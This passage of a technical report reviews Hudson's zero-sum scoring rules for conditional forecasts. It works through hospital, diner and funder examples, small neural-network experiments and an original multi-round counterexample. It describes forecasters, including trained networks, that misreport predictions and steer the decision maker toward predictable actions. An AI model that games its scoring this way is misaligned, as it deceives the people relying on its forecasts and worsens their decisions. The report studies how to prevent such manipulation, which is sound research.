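The hospital now gives the better drug, and the forecaster who reported 25% for it earns 0.75² = 0.5625. The false 100% for the worse drug is not scored. The two claims of 100% offset each other, so the comparison depends only on the true figures of 25% and 30%.

With three forecasters, one person can no longer offset the other two. Suppose all three claim 100% for the better drug and report 30% for the worse one. Even if one of them switches to 0% for the better drug and 100% for the worse one, the averages are 67% and 53%, and the hospital still gives the worse drug. No forecaster can gain by correcting the lie alone, so the bad decision is an equilibrium. Under the optimistic rule, a single honest report of 25% would have been enough to change the decision.

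Hudson gives two ways to deal with larger groups. The first works if forecasters can coordinate, because all but one can then jointly change their reports and gain at the expense of the one left out. In the example, two forecasters who both report 25% for the better drug and 100% for the worse one bring the averages to 50% and 77%, and each gains about 0.28. The second is to pick one forecaster at random and take the option that this forecaster's report favours. Anyone who corrects the lie then has a one-in-three chance of having the corrected report tested, and loses nothing otherwise. In equilibrium every forecaster's report favours the best option, so the random draw does not affect the decision.

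In a December 2024 version of the paper, Hudson also proposes a compromise in which the decision maker usually averages all the forecasts but occasionally leaves out one forecaster at random. He claims that this works for any number of forecasters, but the drug example appears to be a counterexample. When the hospital leaves out one of three forecasters, a lone dissenter can tip the average of the remaining two toward the better drug only by claiming a death rate of at least 70% for the worse one. Most of the time the hospital leaves nobody out, gives the worse drug and scores that claim, which is at least 40 points too high. The dissenter therefore expects to lose unless the hospital leaves someone out at least about a third of the time. The published paper omits the claim. Since two forecasters suffice for everything else, a decision maker who wants to average has little reason to hire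 a third.

### Randomising among acceptable options

A decision maker may need accurate forecasts for some of the options they reject. Hudson's example is an AI system that learns from the predicted results of several actions but can take only one of them. If the forecasts for the other actions were wrong, the system would learn the wrong lesson.

With competition, the decision maker can randomise among only the acceptable options, rather than giving every option some chance. Suppose the hospital chooses among the four treatments from the earlier example: a keyhole operation with a 10% chance of death, an open operation with a 50% chance, and the two drugs. It gives a 1% chance to each treatment with a forecast death rate below 35%, except the best one, which gets the remaining chance. If the forecasts are honest, 98% of patients get the keyhole operation, 1% get each drug and nobody gets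 the open operation. Overall mortality is 10.35%, so gathering the information leads to between three and four more deaths per thousand patients than giving everyone the keyhole operation.

Hudson proves that under zero-sum scoring and an optimistic rule, every forecaster reports the truth in equilibrium for each option that has some chance. The decision maker also ends up with the same probabilities that they would have chosen if they had known the truth. The method of randomising has to meet some mild conditions:

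- Making an option look better never removes its chance of selection.
- Making an option look worse never removes another option's chance.
- If an option has no chance before or after its forecast changes, the change does not affect the chances of the other options.

The hospital's 35% cut-off satisfies all of these. The forecast for the open operation can still be wrong by up to 15 points, the distance between the operation's true death rate and the cut-off. If the error were larger, a rival would gain by claiming that the death rate is just below 35%.

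Unlike Chen and colleagues' method, this one doesn't divide each score by the probability of the action, so the hospital avoids the enormous payments and doesn't need to know the exact probabilities with which it will act. But the incentive to be accurate is weak. A forecaster who is ten percentage points wrong about a drug loses 0.01 if the hospital uses it, which happens one time in a hundred, so the expected loss is 0.0001. A theorem can assume perfect maximisers, who would respond to a loss that small, but a busy human expert might not bother to get the figure right.

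### Whether another scoring rule would do

Several decision rules work with zero-sum scoring, but Hudson proves that no other kind of symmetric scoring rule can both lead to the best option in every equilibrium, given a suitable decision rule, and strictly reward honesty about whichever action the decision maker takes. Every symmetric rule that does both pays each forecaster their own score minus the average of the others' scores, sometimes plus an amount that depends only on the other forecasters' reports. A fixed fee is one such amount, so the hospital can pay its forecasters for taking part even though their scores always add up to zero.

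An informal argument makes the result plausible. Honest forecasters have no motive to steer only if they expect the same reward whichever action the decision maker takes, so something must offset the higher scores they get for predictable outcomes. An offset based on a forecaster's own report would distort that report. The other forecasters' scores provide the right offset because they depend on the same outcome.

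Hudson concludes that incentives for honest conditional forecasts are unlikely to arise by accident in AI systems, and that developers would have to deliberately build in zero-sum scoring. This is right if the goal is to guarantee honesty with a symmetric scoring rule. But the theorem doesn't imply that a model trained in another way will lie, since the model may never learn to exploit its influence. The theorem also doesn't cover asymmetric rules, such as rewarding forecasters with a share of the decision maker's success.

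### Oesterheld's alternative

When Hudson and co-authors first proposed zero-sum scoring in 2023, Caspar Oesterheld asked why a decision maker with two equally informed forecasters should make them compete. Instead, one forecaster could recommend an action in return for a share of the decision maker's success, and the other could predict the result of that action and earn an ordinary strictly proper score.

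In the hospital, the first forecaster would recommend the extra care and the second would report a 20% chance of death. The second forecaster might prefer a patient whose outcome is easier to predict, but it reports only after the first has settled the treatment, so it cannot steer that choice. This scheme gives the hospital the same decision and forecast as zero-sum scoring. It also keeps both forecasters honest when they know different things, which zero-sum scoring does not guarantee.

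Hudson replied with the objection about specifying a utility function, and added that people who could specify one properly could train an AI system to maximise it and would not need forecasts. Oesterheld answered that judging the one outcome that occurs is easier than comparing whole probability distributions over outcomes, as zero-sum scoring requires the decision maker to do. Those distributions could be enormous in any realistic case.

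They also disagreed about which task is safer to give to a human. Hudson argued that someone who sees the full range of possible results before choosing is less likely to overlook a bad one than someone who relies on a utility function they wrote down. Oesterheld replied that the decision maker can inspect the distributions under either method. He also worried that forecasters would look for actions whose distributions *look* good to a human, and expected people to judge a single outcome more reliably than a complicated distribution. Neither offered evidence about how well people do either task, and the answer probably depends on how a forecaster would present thousands of possible outcomes.

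After talking to Johannes Treutlein, one of Hudson's co-authors, Oesterheld conceded that zero-sum scoring has an advantage. His own method works only for a decision maker who maximises expected utility, because the recommending forecaster's expected pay is an average over outcomes. Zero-sum scoring with the optimistic rule works for any consistent ranking of probability distributions. For example, a hospital might refuse every treatment with more than a 5% chance of permanent paralysis and choose the one with the best survival rate among the rest. A payment proportional to each outcome's value cannot represent this limit, but the hospital can easily apply the limit to a set of forecasts. The averaging rule would not be safe for this hospital, because a strict limit violates the independence axiom.

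Oesterheld did not think the concession mattered much, because he finds expected utility a far more plausible guide to decisions than the alternatives. For a decision maker who agrees with him and can judge results afterward, dividing the work looks at least as good as competition. Competition is more attractive to someone who has strict limits on risk, or who fears that a forecaster paid for good results would influence how people judge those results.

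### Experiments with a small model

Hudson tested zero-sum scoring on a small artificial decision problem with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set each outcome's true probability based on the action and eight numbers describing the situation. The simulated decision maker had randomly generated preferences and combined the forecasts optimistically. It could choose any action, but was more likely to choose actions that appeared to have higher expected utility.

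Hudson trained other networks to forecast the outcomes under the log score. The training signal included the effect of each forecast on the decision maker's choice, so a network could improve its score by learning to steer that choice. The first experiment compared this ordinary training with two forms of zero-sum training. In the exact form, the network competed against a frozen copy of itself that made identical forecasts. In the other form, Hudson used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to get two slightly different forecasts from the same model. According to Manifund's report on the project, *Avoiding incentives for performative prediction in AI*, dropout removes the need to train a second model.

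With ordinary training, the network was the most accurate of all on the actions that the decision maker tended to take. Its average accuracy over all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's utility stopped improving at about the same point. The network was steering the choice towards predictable actions and misreporting the rest. Hudson explains that this problem reinforced itself. As the forecast for an action got worse, training pushed the network harder to prevent that action and did less to encourage corrections that would make it more likely.

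Under both forms of zero-sum training, accuracy rose on both measures and the decision maker's utility continued to climb. The differences from ordinary training in accuracy and utility were statistically significant.

In the second experiment, Hudson started with a network that had already learned to steer and tried to train it to stop. The baseline this time was training that ignored the effect of the forecasts on the decision, much like learning from historical records. The exact form of competition performed about the same as this baseline. The dropout form reduced steering faster and levelled off at higher accuracy and utility, though only its advantage over the baseline was statistically significant.

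The similarity between exact competition and the baseline has a simple explanation. Let d(a) be the chance that the decision maker takes action a, and let P′ be the frozen copy's forecast. The network tries to maximise

Σₐ d(a) · [s(P(a), Q(a)) − s(P′(a), Q(a))].

A small change in the forecast P can alter both d(a) and the score in brackets. But when the rival is an identical copy, the bracketed score is zero, so changing d(a) has no effect on the total. The network then gains only by improving its accuracy, as in training that ignores influence. With dropout, the bracketed scores are usually not zero, so the network also gains by making the decision maker more likely to take the actions on which the network beats its rival.

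Hudson speculates that dropout did better because this extra push can free a network that has settled into avoiding some action. The 2024 version of the paper instead suggested that dropout led the decision maker to try a wider range of actions. The experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations.

The results did not change much when Hudson used the averaging rule, the Brier score or more than two sampled forecasts, or first trained the network on historical data. They also held when the decision maker considered only actions with above-median expected utility. This last check matters because the main experiments gave every action some chance of being chosen, whereas the central theorem concerns a decision maker who never randomises.

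The experiments are good evidence that gradient training can find the honest solution when steering is possible and the rivals are nearly identical. They are weaker evidence about forecasters with different knowledge, since dropout produces only small disagreements within one model. The decision maker also makes a single choice among eight fully specified actions, so no forecaster had to predict what it would later choose within a category. The experiments therefore do not test backward induction.

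As of October 2026, there appears to be no published test of zero-sum conditional forecasts with language models. The nearest work uses other mechanisms. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies language-model agents that tell a system how relevant they are, after which the system gives a limited number of places to the highest-ranked agents. It applies Boutilier's compensation rule and adds a payment based on audits to discourage agents from misreporting to change the allocation. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) cites another 2026 study in which scoring rules elicited truthful reports from language models that shared the same prior beliefs. This suggests that language models can respond to scoring incentives, but not that competition would keep them honest when their forecasts decide which option gets tested.

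## Choosing by category and reasoning backward

The theorem for a single round assumes that forecasts cannot change the outcome probabilities of each option. A coarse option breaks this assumption, because the decision maker fills in the details after reading the forecast. The 2023 proposal by Hudson and co-authors gives the example of a diner choosing between pizza and a burger, who asks how they will rate the meal afterwards. Neither option names a restaurant, so a forecaster could use the prediction to push the diner towards a standardised one, where the rating is easier to predict.

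Suppose this diner always gives a chain pizzeria 6 out of 10. A family-run pizzeria gets a 10 on 70% of visits and a 4 on the other 30%, for an average of 8.2. Any burger gets a 5. The diner asks for one forecast for pizza and one for a burger, and treats the pizza forecast as a hint about which pizzeria to choose. If the forecaster predicts a 6 with certainty, the diner goes to the chain and gives it a 6, so the forecast is correct. If the forecaster predicts a 70% chance of a 10 and a 30% chance of a 4, the diner goes to the family-run place, and that forecast is also correct.

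A lone forecaster will predict the certain 6, because this forecast gets a Brier score of 1, while the accurate forecast for the family-run place averages 0.58. The diner chooses pizza either way but gets the worse lunch with this forecast, and an audit would find nothing wrong with it.

Hudson describes a similar diner who asks a forecaster about each nearby restaurant without saying what they would order there. If the forecaster predicts that the diner won't enjoy the meal, that can lead the diner to order something cheap.

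More detailed options leave the forecaster less room for this. The choice of dish at a named restaurant is harder to influence than the choice of restaurant, and once the diner has also specified the dish, nothing is left to choose. But the number of options grows quickly. Four cuisines with five restaurants each and thirty dishes per restaurant make 600 lunches. A treatment plan with ten yes-or-no details has 1,024 versions, and one with twenty has 1,048,576, which is more forecasts than any doctor could read, especially if each gives probabilities for many outcomes.

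### Halving the options

The 2023 proposal avoids the long list by asking about groups of actions. The decision maker, with at least two forecasters under zero-sum scoring, does the following:

1. Split the remaining actions into two sets of equal size, or as close to equal as possible.
2. Ask each forecaster what will happen if the final choice comes from one set, and what will happen if it comes from the other.
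3. Keep the set with the more attractive forecast and discard the other. If the forecasters disagree, judge each set by its most favourable forecast.
4. Repeat until only one action remains, then take it.

Once the outcome is known, the decision maker scores the forecasts for the sets they kept but not those for the discarded sets, just as forecasts for rejected actions go unscored in a single round.

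The decision maker can describe each set by one feature, without listing its members, and add another feature in each round. Hudson suggests that a diner could ask first about the cuisine, then the restaurant and then the menu item. A hospital could ask first about surgery versus drugs, then about the type of operation and then about the anaesthetic.

The forecasts in step 2 are category forecasts. Let c(A) be the action the decision maker will finally take if they keep set A, and let Q(a) be the true outcome probabilities of action a. The correct category forecast for A is then Q(c(A)). It describes one action in A, and the other actions matter only because they help determine which one the decision maker takes.

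This removes the problem with the pizza forecast. The diner no longer needs it to choose a pizzeria, because the next round gives a separate forecast for each one. If those forecasts are honest, the diner will choose the family-run place, whatever the first-round forecast was. Predicting a certain 6 for pizza would now be false, and the only correct forecast is a 70% chance of a 10 and a 30% chance of a 4. The later rounds fix the coarse option's outcome probabilities, as the single-round theorem requires.

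The diner has to keep narrowing the choice until the remaining details no longer matter. If they stop at the restaurant and let the forecast for it guide their order, the forecaster can still influence which dish they choose.

### Surgery and drugs

Suppose a hospital has two operations and two drugs for a seriously ill patient. The operations carry a 20% and an 80% chance of death, and the drugs carry a 40% and a 45% chance. The hospital first asks a forecaster about surgery and drugs, chooses one category, and then asks about the two treatments in it.

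| How the forecasters judge a category | Surgery | Drugs | Hospital keeps | Final chance of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of its members | 50% | 42.5% | drugs | 40% |
| Backward induction | 20% | 40% | surgery | 20% |

The averages would be correct only if the hospital tossed a coin to choose the treatment within a category. The dangerous operation raises the average for surgery by 30 points, although nobody would perform it. Choosing drugs based on these averages doubles the patient's chance of dying.

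With backward induction, each category forecast equals the figure for the treatment the hospital would choose in the second round. The hospital therefore keeps surgery and then chooses the 20% operation.

Zero-sum scoring also gives the forecasters an incentive to reason backward. Suppose both report the averages. The hospital then chooses drugs and gives the 40% drug, and the forecasters tie. But if one of them changes the forecast for surgery to 20%, the hospital follows the more favourable forecast and performs the safer operation. The forecaster who still says 50% is then 30 points too high, so the other gains 0.30² = 0.09 under the quadratic score.

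When everyone reasons correctly, the forecast for the category the hospital keeps matches the next round's forecast for the best treatment in it. Surgery gets 20% in the first round, and the safer operation gets 20% in the second. If the forecasters give 10% for drugs and then 40% and 45% for the individual drugs, the hospital can tell that something went wrong, but it has already discarded surgery. An early mistake can do more harm than a late one because it can remove all the good treatments at once.

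The hospital learns much less about the category it rejects. As with a single rejected action, competition keeps the error in the drug forecast within the true gap between the best drug and the best treatment. That gap is 20 points here, so the forecast could be anything from just above 20% to 60%.

If the hospital needs to know how good the best drug is, it can occasionally give patients that drug. Hudson and co-authors observe that a decision maker can randomise among the best members of different categories and still get accurate forecasts for all of them. If 1% of patients receive the drug, with 40% mortality, and the rest have the operation, with 20% mortality, overall mortality is 20.2%. That is two more deaths per thousand patients than if everyone had the operation.

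### The proof by induction

In the example, the hospital ends with the best of four treatments. The 2023 proposal uses mathematical induction to extend this result to any number of treatments. If the hospital compares two sets and then keeps halving the one it prefers, it ends with the best treatment in either set. The proof establishes this for the smallest case and then shows that each larger case follows from the smaller ones.

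1. **Base case.** If each set contains one treatment, the hospital faces an ordinary choice between two treatments. By the single-round theorem, it takes the better one.
2. **Inductive hypothesis.** Assume that the claim holds whenever neither set has more than n − 1 treatments, where n is at least 2.
3. Now take two sets, A and B, with at most n treatments each. Suppose the hospital keeps A. If A has only one treatment, the hospital takes it. Otherwise the hospital splits A into two smaller sets. Each contains at least one treatment, so neither can contain more than n − 1.
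4. By the inductive hypothesis, the hospital will end with the best treatment in A. The outcome probabilities for keeping A are therefore the same as those for the best treatment in A.
5. The same argument applies to B.
6. **Replacement.** The hospital can therefore replace A with its best member and B with its best member, without changing what would happen after either choice. This leaves a choice between two single treatments. By the single-round theorem, the hospital keeps the set with the better best member.
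7. By line 4, the hospital then ends with the best treatment in that set, which is also the best treatment in A and B together.

For the operations and drugs, n is 2. The base case covers the comparisons between the two operations and between the two drugs. Line 6 then replaces surgery with the 20% operation and drugs with the 40% drug. Once the claim holds for sets of two, it holds for sets of three, then four, and so on.

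The proof relies on the assumptions of the single-round theorem. It assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities and know that the hospital will follow the procedure to the end. Line 6 also assumes that forecasters in an early round care only about that round's score, which isn't obviously true if the same people also earn scores in later rounds.

Line 7 relies on the hospital's consistent ranking. If the best operation is better than the best drug, and the best drug is better than the other drug, then the best operation is also better than the other drug. Without this property, the best treatment in the better set might not be the best overall.

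### How to divide the options

The proof does not require operations to be grouped together. The hospital could pair the 20% operation with the 45% drug, and the 80% operation with the 40% drug. Backward induction would again give category forecasts of 20% and 40%, and the hospital would choose the same operation. It would choose that operation however the four treatments were divided.

Forecasts based on averages don't have this property. With the mixed groups, the averages are 32.5% and 60%, so the hospital keeps the group containing the best treatment and ends up choosing the right operation. With surgery in one group and drugs in the other, it ends up choosing a drug. The treatments and the forecasting method are the same in both cases, so the results differ only because of how somebody happened to group the treatments.

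The grouping can also matter if the hospital randomises according to how attractive each option looks. Suppose it has two operations and one drug, all equally good. The drug has a one-in-three chance of being chosen if the hospital picks at random among the three treatments, but a one-in-two chance if it first picks at random between surgery and drugs. Hudson and co-authors therefore limit their claim about grouping to a decision maker who always takes the preferred action.

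Research on voting shows what can happen without a consistent ranking. McKelvey and Niemi (1978), in *A multistage game representation of sophisticated voting for binary procedures*, model a series of votes between two alternatives as a game with several stages. *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains* does the same for groups that decide one issue at a time, and assumes that all the voters know each other's preferences. Voters who look ahead use backward induction, as the forecasters do, and treat each earlier vote as a choice between the final results it would lead to. Suppose that three doctors rank three treatments as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. A majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the first vote is between C and the pair A and B, the doctors know that A would beat B in the later vote, so they compare A with C, and C wins. Similarly, A or B would win if it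 stood alone in the first vote, so whoever groups the treatments can pick the winner. This could happen to a hospital committee that votes at each step, though not to a single decision maker with a consistent ranking.

### Counting the comparisons

Each comparison removes half of the remaining actions, or nearly half if their number is odd. With n actions, the decision maker needs at most log₂ n comparisons, rounded up. If the decision maker instead read a forecast for every action and compared the best one so far with the next, this would take n − 1 comparisons.

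| Number of actions | Comparisons when halving | Forecasts read from each forecaster when halving | Comparisons when reading every forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 20 | 1,023 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 40 | 1,048,575 |

With four treatments, the hospital reads as many forecasts as it would without categories, but with a million treatments it reads 40 forecasts from each forecaster instead of a million. Ten more yes-or-no details multiply the number of plans by 1,024 but add only ten comparisons. A decision maker can therefore specify actions in great detail, which is the point of using conditional forecasts.

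Choosing by familiar categories usually takes more comparisons than halving. A diner who wants the best of 600 lunches could compare four cuisines, then the five restaurants in the chosen cuisine, then the thirty dishes at the chosen restaurant. This takes 3 + 4 + 29 = 36 comparisons, while halving the options at each level takes 2 + 3 + 5 = 10. The diner might still prefer to ask about cuisines, because questions about arbitrary halves of a menu would be hard to follow. The inductive argument works for either method, because it doesn't need the two sets to be the same size.

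### Naming the choice in advance

Hudson shows that a decision maker can sometimes finish after a single comparison, however many actions there are. Before the search begins, they ask a forecaster which action they will finally take. They put this action in one set and the rest in a second set, and ask for category forecasts for both. If the named action looks better than the rest, they take it. Otherwise they discard it and search among the others by halving.

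Unlike the category forecasts, the prediction of the final choice is neither conditional nor part of the zero-sum competition. The decision maker can use any ordinary strictly proper scoring rule for it. The simplest version to follow pays the forecaster one unit if the named action is the one finally taken, and nothing otherwise. For the operations and drugs, this gives the following results, provided that the category forecasts are honest:

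| Named treatment | Forecast for it | Forecast for all the others | Treatment finally taken | Payment for the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% operation | 20% | 40% | 20% operation | 1 |
| 40% drug | 40% | 20% | 20% operation | 0 |
| 45% drug | 45% | 20% | 20% operation | 0 |
| 80% operation | 80% | 20% | 20% operation | 0 |

The fourth column is the same in every row because the hospital ends up with the best treatment whatever the forecaster names. The prediction therefore has no effect on what it predicts, so a strictly proper scoring rule works as usual, and the forecaster earns the payment only by naming the best treatment. In equilibrium the forecaster names the 20% operation, and the hospital confirms it with one comparison.

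The hospital can't skip this comparison, because if it took whatever treatment the forecaster named, every prediction would come true. A forecaster could name the 80% operation and collect the full payment once the hospital performed it.

Naming the wrong plan does little harm as long as the category forecasts are honest. With 1,024 plans, the hospital uses one comparison to reject the named plan and at most ten more to search the other 1,023. The maximum of eleven is one more than it would have needed without asking for a name.

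The hospital should have someone outside the zero-sum competition name the treatment. Suppose one of the two competing forecasters names it instead and picks the 40% drug by mistake. This forecaster can still collect the payment by claiming that the drug has a death rate just below 20%. Under the optimistic rule, the hospital believes the claim and gives the drug. The forecaster loses about 0.20² = 0.04 to an honest rival but receives one unit for having named the treatment correctly, while the patient's chance of dying doubles. A separate forecaster with no influence over the category forecasts cannot do this. A payment below 0.04 would also remove the temptation, but the hospital would have to know the true death rates to calculate that limit.

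This arrangement resembles paying a forecaster a share of the hospital's success for recommending an action, because in both cases the hospital starts with a single suggestion. But here the payment depends only on whether the hospital chose the named treatment, which anyone can check.

### The work left to the forecasters

The hospital compares very few sets because the forecasters compare the individual treatment plans. To answer the first question about 1,024 plans, they must find the best plan in each set of 512, which takes 511 direct comparisons per set, or 1,022 for both. The hospital then compares the two sets, bringing the total to 1,023, the same number it would need to search the whole list itself. Its later comparisons only repeat ones the forecasters have already made.

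Naming the choice in advance doesn't reduce this work. The forecaster who names it has to find the best of the 1,024 plans, and the other forecasters have to know whether any of the remaining 1,023 is better.

In practice, a good forecaster may rule out many options without examining each one. In his 2023 exchange with Hudson, Oesterheld gave the example of choosing between chocolate ice cream, strawberry ice cream and mud. A forecaster who knows that nobody will choose the mud has little reason to predict what eating it would be like. They only need to think about it enough to be sure that a rival couldn't profit by recommending it. Likewise, a surgeon can dismiss a whole type of operation for a patient whose heart is too weak for it. But a million detailed plans could include an excellent one that looks bad at first glance, and if all the forecasters overlook it, the hospital will too.

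The forecasters also need to know what the decision maker wants. This is easy when the only concern is survival. The diner is harder to predict because their choice of pizzeria depends on how they feel about risk. They will choose the family-run place if they care about the average rating, but the chain if they mainly want to avoid a bad lunch, in which case the correct forecast for pizza is a 6 with certainty. A forecaster who misjudges the diner's attitude to risk will get the category forecast wrong even with perfect knowledge of both pizzerias.

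The hospital will probably have to pay the forecasters a fixed fee for this work, on top of their zero-sum scores. Such a fee is harmless in a single round, but Hudson sets it to zero for the search. A fee for each round can reward the forecasters for prolonging the search. Suppose three treatments remain, and the hospital compares one with the other two. The search ends if it keeps the single treatment, but keeping the pair leads to another round and another fee.

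Suppose the single treatment has a 20% chance of death and the better treatment in the pair has a 25% chance. If both forecasters claim a 60% chance of death for the single treatment, the hospital keeps the pair. Either forecaster could gain 0.40² = 0.16 by correcting this claim, but would lose the next round's fee of one unit. Neither has a reason to correct it, so the patient gets the worse treatment. The hospital can avoid this by paying one fee for the whole search, however many rounds it takes.

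## When the same forecasters are scored in every round

The inductive proof treats each later round as if it stood alone, which is reasonable if the forecasters in that round have nothing at stake except its score. But suppose the hospital keeps surgery and then asks the same forecasters about the two operations. Their forecasts for surgery have not yet been scored. That score will depend on which operation the hospital performs, and their new forecasts help decide that. A forecaster can therefore use the second round to make a first-round forecast come true.

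Zero-sum scoring does remove the opposite motive. If everyone expects a score of zero in each later round, nobody gains by steering the hospital towards a category for the sake of later scores. Hudson claims that the search "maintains the incentives for honesty even as predictions can affect later predictions". But later predictions can also affect the scores of earlier ones.

### The stake left over from round one

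With more than two outcomes, the quadratic score adds up the squared errors for all of them. Write |P − Q|² for that sum when the forecast is P and the truth is Q. Let R be one forecaster's report for the category that the decision maker kept, and R′ the opponent's. If the decision maker finally takes action a, the first forecaster's expected score from round one is

T(a) = |R′ − Q(a)|² − |R − Q(a)|².

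The difference between two actions a and b in the category is

T(a) − T(b) = 2 Σₒ [R(o) − R′(o)] · [Q(a, o) − Q(b, o)].

If the two forecasters gave the same report for the category, the first bracket is zero for every outcome. Neither forecaster then has a reason to influence the later action for the sake of the old forecasts, so the second round can be analyzed on its own. If their reports differ, they generally have equal and opposite stakes in the later choice.

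So the induction works as long as all forecasters report the same thing in round one. But proving that honesty is an equilibrium also requires showing that no forecaster gains by deviating from it, and a forecaster who deviates in round one makes the reports differ.

### A counterexample with three outcomes

The following counterexample is original to this report, not from Hudson's papers. It adds each forecaster's scores over both rounds and uses the optimistic rule.

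A research funder can support one of three projects. The funder values a bad outcome at 0, a good outcome at 1 and a superb outcome at 100. None of the projects can have a superb outcome.

| Project | Category | Bad | Good | Superb | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| a2 | A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| b | B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

By backward induction, the forecast for category A should be (0.1, 0.9, 0), because the funder will choose a2 from that category. The opponent reports this forecast and stays honest in the second round. The other forecaster, the deviator, instead reports a1's distribution for A, (0.5, 0.5, 0). Both report honestly on B. The funder uses the more favourable forecast for A, which is worth 0.9, and keeps A.

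The deviator is now in effect betting against the funder. Their first-round report will earn 1.12 if the outcome is bad and lose 0.48 if it is good. The bet's expected value is −0.32 if the funder supports a2 and +0.32 if the funder supports a1.

In the second round, the deviator reports (0.495, 0.5, 0.005) for a1 and the truth for a2. The false 0.5% chance of a superb outcome raises a1's apparent utility from 0.5 to 1.0, so a1 looks better than a2.

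| Deviator's second-round report | Project chosen | Score from round one | Score from round two | Deviator's total | Funder's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | a2 | −0.32 | 0 | −0.32 | 0.9 |
| Overstates a1 | a1 | +0.32 | −0.00005 | +0.31995 | 0.5 |

The second-round lie lowers the forecaster's score by 2 × 0.005² = 0.00005. In a standalone round, even this tiny loss would deter a perfect maximiser, because the lie would bring no gain. Here the lie turns a loss of 0.32 into a gain of the same size. Honesty by both forecasters in both rounds is therefore not an equilibrium.

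The funder could give the last round more weight, but the second round would need more than 13,000 times the weight of the first. A lie that makes a1 look better than a2 can lose a forecaster as little as about 0.000024, and the extra weight would have to make that loss larger than the gain. The factor would be larger still if a superb outcome were worth more than 100. Paying for only one round, drawn at random at the end, would not help, because it would halve both the gain and the loss.

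### Why the opponent cannot fully deter it

An opponent who expects this attack can defend a2 in round two by exaggerating its prospects, for example by claiming a chance of about 45% that it will be superb. The deviator can respond with a still larger claim for a1, or can profit from the opponent's error by letting the funder choose a2. Either way, the deviator expects to gain less than 0.02.

The deviator can do better with a less extreme report in round one. Suppose they report (0.3, 0.7, 0) for A, halfway between a1 and a2, while the opponent still reports a2's distribution. The score from round one is then

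- if the funder chooses a1: 0.32 − 0.08 = +0.24
- if the funder chooses a2: 0 − 0.08 = −0.08.

In round two the deviator reports (0.34, 0.34, 0.32) for a1 and the truth for a2. The first report greatly exaggerates a1's value, making it look worth 32.34, and has a squared error of 0.16² + 0.16² + 0.32² = 0.1536.

If the funder chooses a1, the deviator expects at least 0.24 − 0.1536 = 0.0864. Any error in the opponent's forecast for a1 adds to this.

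The opponent can prevent that choice only by making a2 look worth at least 32.34 too. The most accurate forecast that does this is about (0, 0.683, 0.317), which has a squared error of 0.1² + 0.2166² + 0.3166², or about 0.157. The deviator gains that amount because their own forecast for a2 is accurate. Subtracting the 0.08 lost in round one leaves a net gain of about 0.077.

The deviator therefore secures at least about 0.077 whatever the opponent does in round two. As in a single round, both forecasters must expect a score of zero in equilibrium, here because either could copy the other's whole strategy and tie. The deviator's positive score therefore rules out the original honest equilibrium and any other in which a forecaster is sure to report honestly in round one, however they plan to respond later.

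The halfway report works well because, when the forecasters compete over the second choice, each is willing to exaggerate until doing so loses them about half the difference between the two results. The first-round forecasts are then worth roughly what they would be if a1 and a2 were equally likely, in which case the best forecast is the average of the two. This rough argument does not solve the whole game, but it suggests that adding up scores over rounds pulls category forecasts towards averages, the same mistake that led the hospital to choose drugs over the best operation.

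### Other versions of the procedure

The averaging rule is easier to exploit than the optimistic rule because exploiting it doesn't require a superb outcome. After the same first-round reports, A has an average worth of 0.7, and the funder still keeps it. In the second round, the deviator can tell the truth about a1 and claim that a2 always ends badly. The averages are then 0.5 for a1 and 0.45 for a2, so the funder chooses a1. The lie about a2 is never scored, and the deviator collects the full 0.32.

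Under the optimistic rule, the superb outcome matters because it lets the deviator exaggerate while losing little score. If the only outcomes are survival and death, the deviator loses more by lying. Suppose the hospital's last two plans carry a 10% and a 50% chance of death. To get the worse plan chosen against an honest opponent, the deviator must claim that its chance of death is just below 10%. Under the hospital's original quadratic score, this loses the deviator about 0.40² = 0.16. A single earlier round in which the deviator reported 50% and the opponent 10% would gain 0.16, which is not quite enough to make up the loss.

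However, a long search has many rounds before the last. With 1,024 plans there are ten rounds, and the deviator can report 50% for the kept category in the first nine. The final lie then makes all nine of those forecasts accurate. The deviator gains about 9 × 0.16 − 0.16 = 1.28, and the patient's chance of dying rises from 10% to 50%.

The opponent has a better defence here than in the funder's case. They can claim a 0% chance of death for the better plan, which worsens their score by only 0.01, and the deviator can match this claim but not beat it. The result then depends on how the hospital breaks ties.

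Asking someone to name the final choice in advance does not prevent profitable misreporting either. Suppose that person names a2, and the funder compares it with the pair of a1 and b. The honest forecast for the pair is a1's distribution, worth 0.5. The deviator instead reports (0.7925, 0.2, 0.0075), which is b's distribution with a small chance of a superb outcome added. This makes the pair look worth 0.95, so the funder rejects a2. In the next round the deviator reports (0.796, 0.2, 0.004) for b, worth 0.6, and the funder chooses b over a1. The deviator gains about 0.18, and the funder ends up with the worst of the three projects.

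### What Hudson's theorem assumes

Hudson's search theorem may not cover this situation. The published algorithm uses "predictions from n agents" in each round, but Hudson does not specify whether the agents stay the same. Hudson's longer account, *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, describes each category forecast as conditional on "re-running the process on each subset". If every run starts with forecasters who have nothing at stake from earlier runs, the counterexample does not apply.

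The full proof is in a technical appendix that was not available to check, and it may contain such an assumption. Hudson rules out extra payments on top of the zero-sum scores in the main text, but this is not enough by itself, because the counterexample has no such payments.

### A fresh pair for each round

The simplest fix is to use a new pair of forecasters in every round. Once the outcome is known, the decision maker rewards each pair only for the forecasts it gave in its own round, and the pairs do not share rewards.

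The induction then works from the end:

1. The last pair have no earlier forecasts to protect. By the single-round theorem, the decision maker takes the better of the last two actions.
2. This is true whatever the earlier pairs reported, so the previous pair cannot change what would happen inside either category.
3. Each category in the previous round therefore has fixed outcome probabilities, those of its best action. The single-round theorem applies to that round as well, and the same reasoning carries back to the first.

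Step 2 requires the later pairs to play an equilibrium after any earlier reports, including unexpected ones. Otherwise an unexpected forecast in round one might still distort the later choice.

In the funder's case, the first-round deviator again reports (0.5, 0.5, 0) for A, but cannot take part in the second round. The new pair have no reason to favour a1, so the funder chooses a2 and the deviator loses 0.32.

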